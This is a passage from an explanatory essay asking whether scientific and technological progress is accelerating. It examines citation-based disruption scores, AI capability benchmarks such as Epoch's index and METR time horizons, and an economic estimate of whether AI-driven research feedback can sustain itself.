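In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for signs of a slowdown in 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million US patents. They used citations to measure whether a new work replaced earlier ones or built on them. When a paper changes a field, later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it drew on, whereas they tend to cite both if it adds to an existing line of research.

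The score for each paper is

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

Using citations from the first five years after publication, Park and his colleagues found that the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. For patents it fell by about 80 to 90 per cent between 1980 and 2010. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* describes the result as a claim that innovation had dropped by at least 90 per cent. That overstates the finding, because the average score fell while the number of highly disruptive papers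 published each year stayed roughly constant. As in Huebner's figures, total output rose much faster than the number of important works. A constant number of breakthroughs would be evidence against acceleration, but not of decline.

In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that errors in the data had produced the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count any later papers as citing those references, so B and R are both zero. The paper then gets the maximum score of 1 if it is cited at all. Such records are more common among older papers, which raises the early averages. When Holst and colleagues checked the original documents, most contained references that the database had missed. The charts of the scores had mistakenly left these records out, although the averages included them.

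Holst and colleagues then shuffled the citations at random and found a similar decline, much as O'Meara and Beaulieu had reproduced their pattern from shuffled evolutionary data. Park and colleagues replied that disruption still fell significantly when they excluded papers without references. The two groups now disagree mainly about how large the fall was. Until they agree, the 90 per cent figure is not good evidence that science slowed down.

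### How fast is AI improving?

AI is the strongest case for continued acceleration, and researchers can track its progress month by month. One of the main measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines many tests into one scale, because a single test stops being useful when models can answer nearly all of it.

The highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. In September 2026 it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore sped up once and has been roughly steady since.

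"Steady" progress is linear if each point on the scale stands for the same amount of capability, and exponential if each point multiplies capability by the same factor. The data can't show which is right, because nobody has a natural unit of capability. The growth rate hasn't kept rising since 2024 on either reading, whereas on a hyperbola it would have.

The other main measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The tasks are mostly in software and related fields. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

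This series has accelerated more clearly than Epoch's, but its exact pace is uncertain. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. That is longer than 89 days, but it is based on a higher success rate, so it doesn't prove that progress slowed.

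In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, its true horizon could be 20 hours or 200, so METR can't tell from these tasks whether the horizon is still doubling at the same rate, doubling faster or levelling off. Someone plotting the measured values might therefore mistake the limit of the test for the top of an S-curve.

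### Is AI's feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A fast trend may depend on rapidly growing inputs. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and companies can't keep that up indefinitely. Kurzweil's explanation depends on whether AI progress would keep accelerating if those inputs stopped growing.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a "self-sustaining acceleration" and work out when it would happen. They follow a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

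(return to research) × (effect of AI on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The condition is the same as an exponent above 1 in the growth equation.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind them have both roughly tripled each year. For the effect of algorithms on AI, they use 6.5, based on how Epoch's index rises with computing power. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

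Nobody has measured that effect properly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made software engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

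On these figures, the feedback loop's total strength is about 0.56, so an initial improvement of 1 per cent leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.31 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. The feedback more than doubles the initial improvement, but each round is smaller than the last, so continued progress still depends on more people and computers.

The estimate could easily be too high or too low. It may be too high because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gains, and because a faster engineer speeds up only part of a research project. It may be too low because an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and the researchers think the effect is growing. The other assumptions matter just as much. If the return to research were 1.8 instead of 1, the feedback would already be strong enough.

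The indirect evidence is also divided. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. But new algorithms may work only with ever more computing power, the easiest improvements may run out, and local opposition has led to cancelled data centres. AI could also get much better at tasks with a clear score, such as making a training program run faster, without improving as much at choosing what to research.

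### What can a few years of AI show?

AI's recent progress is much more relevant to Kurzweil's forecast for this century than to his curve. The years since 2023 are less than a billionth of the time since life began, and AI has so far contributed only one milestone to Modis's list. Whether progress in AI stopped tomorrow or doubled in speed, the earlier points on the chart would stay where they are, with the same problems of selection and dating.

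The choice of technology also matters, since airliner speeds or processor clock speeds would give the opposite impression. AI attracts attention because it is improving quickly now, so using it to represent all technology repeats the bias in the milestone lists.

AI would be better evidence for general acceleration if it made major advances arrive sooner in other fields, such as medicine and energy. So far its measured effect on the wider economy is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.
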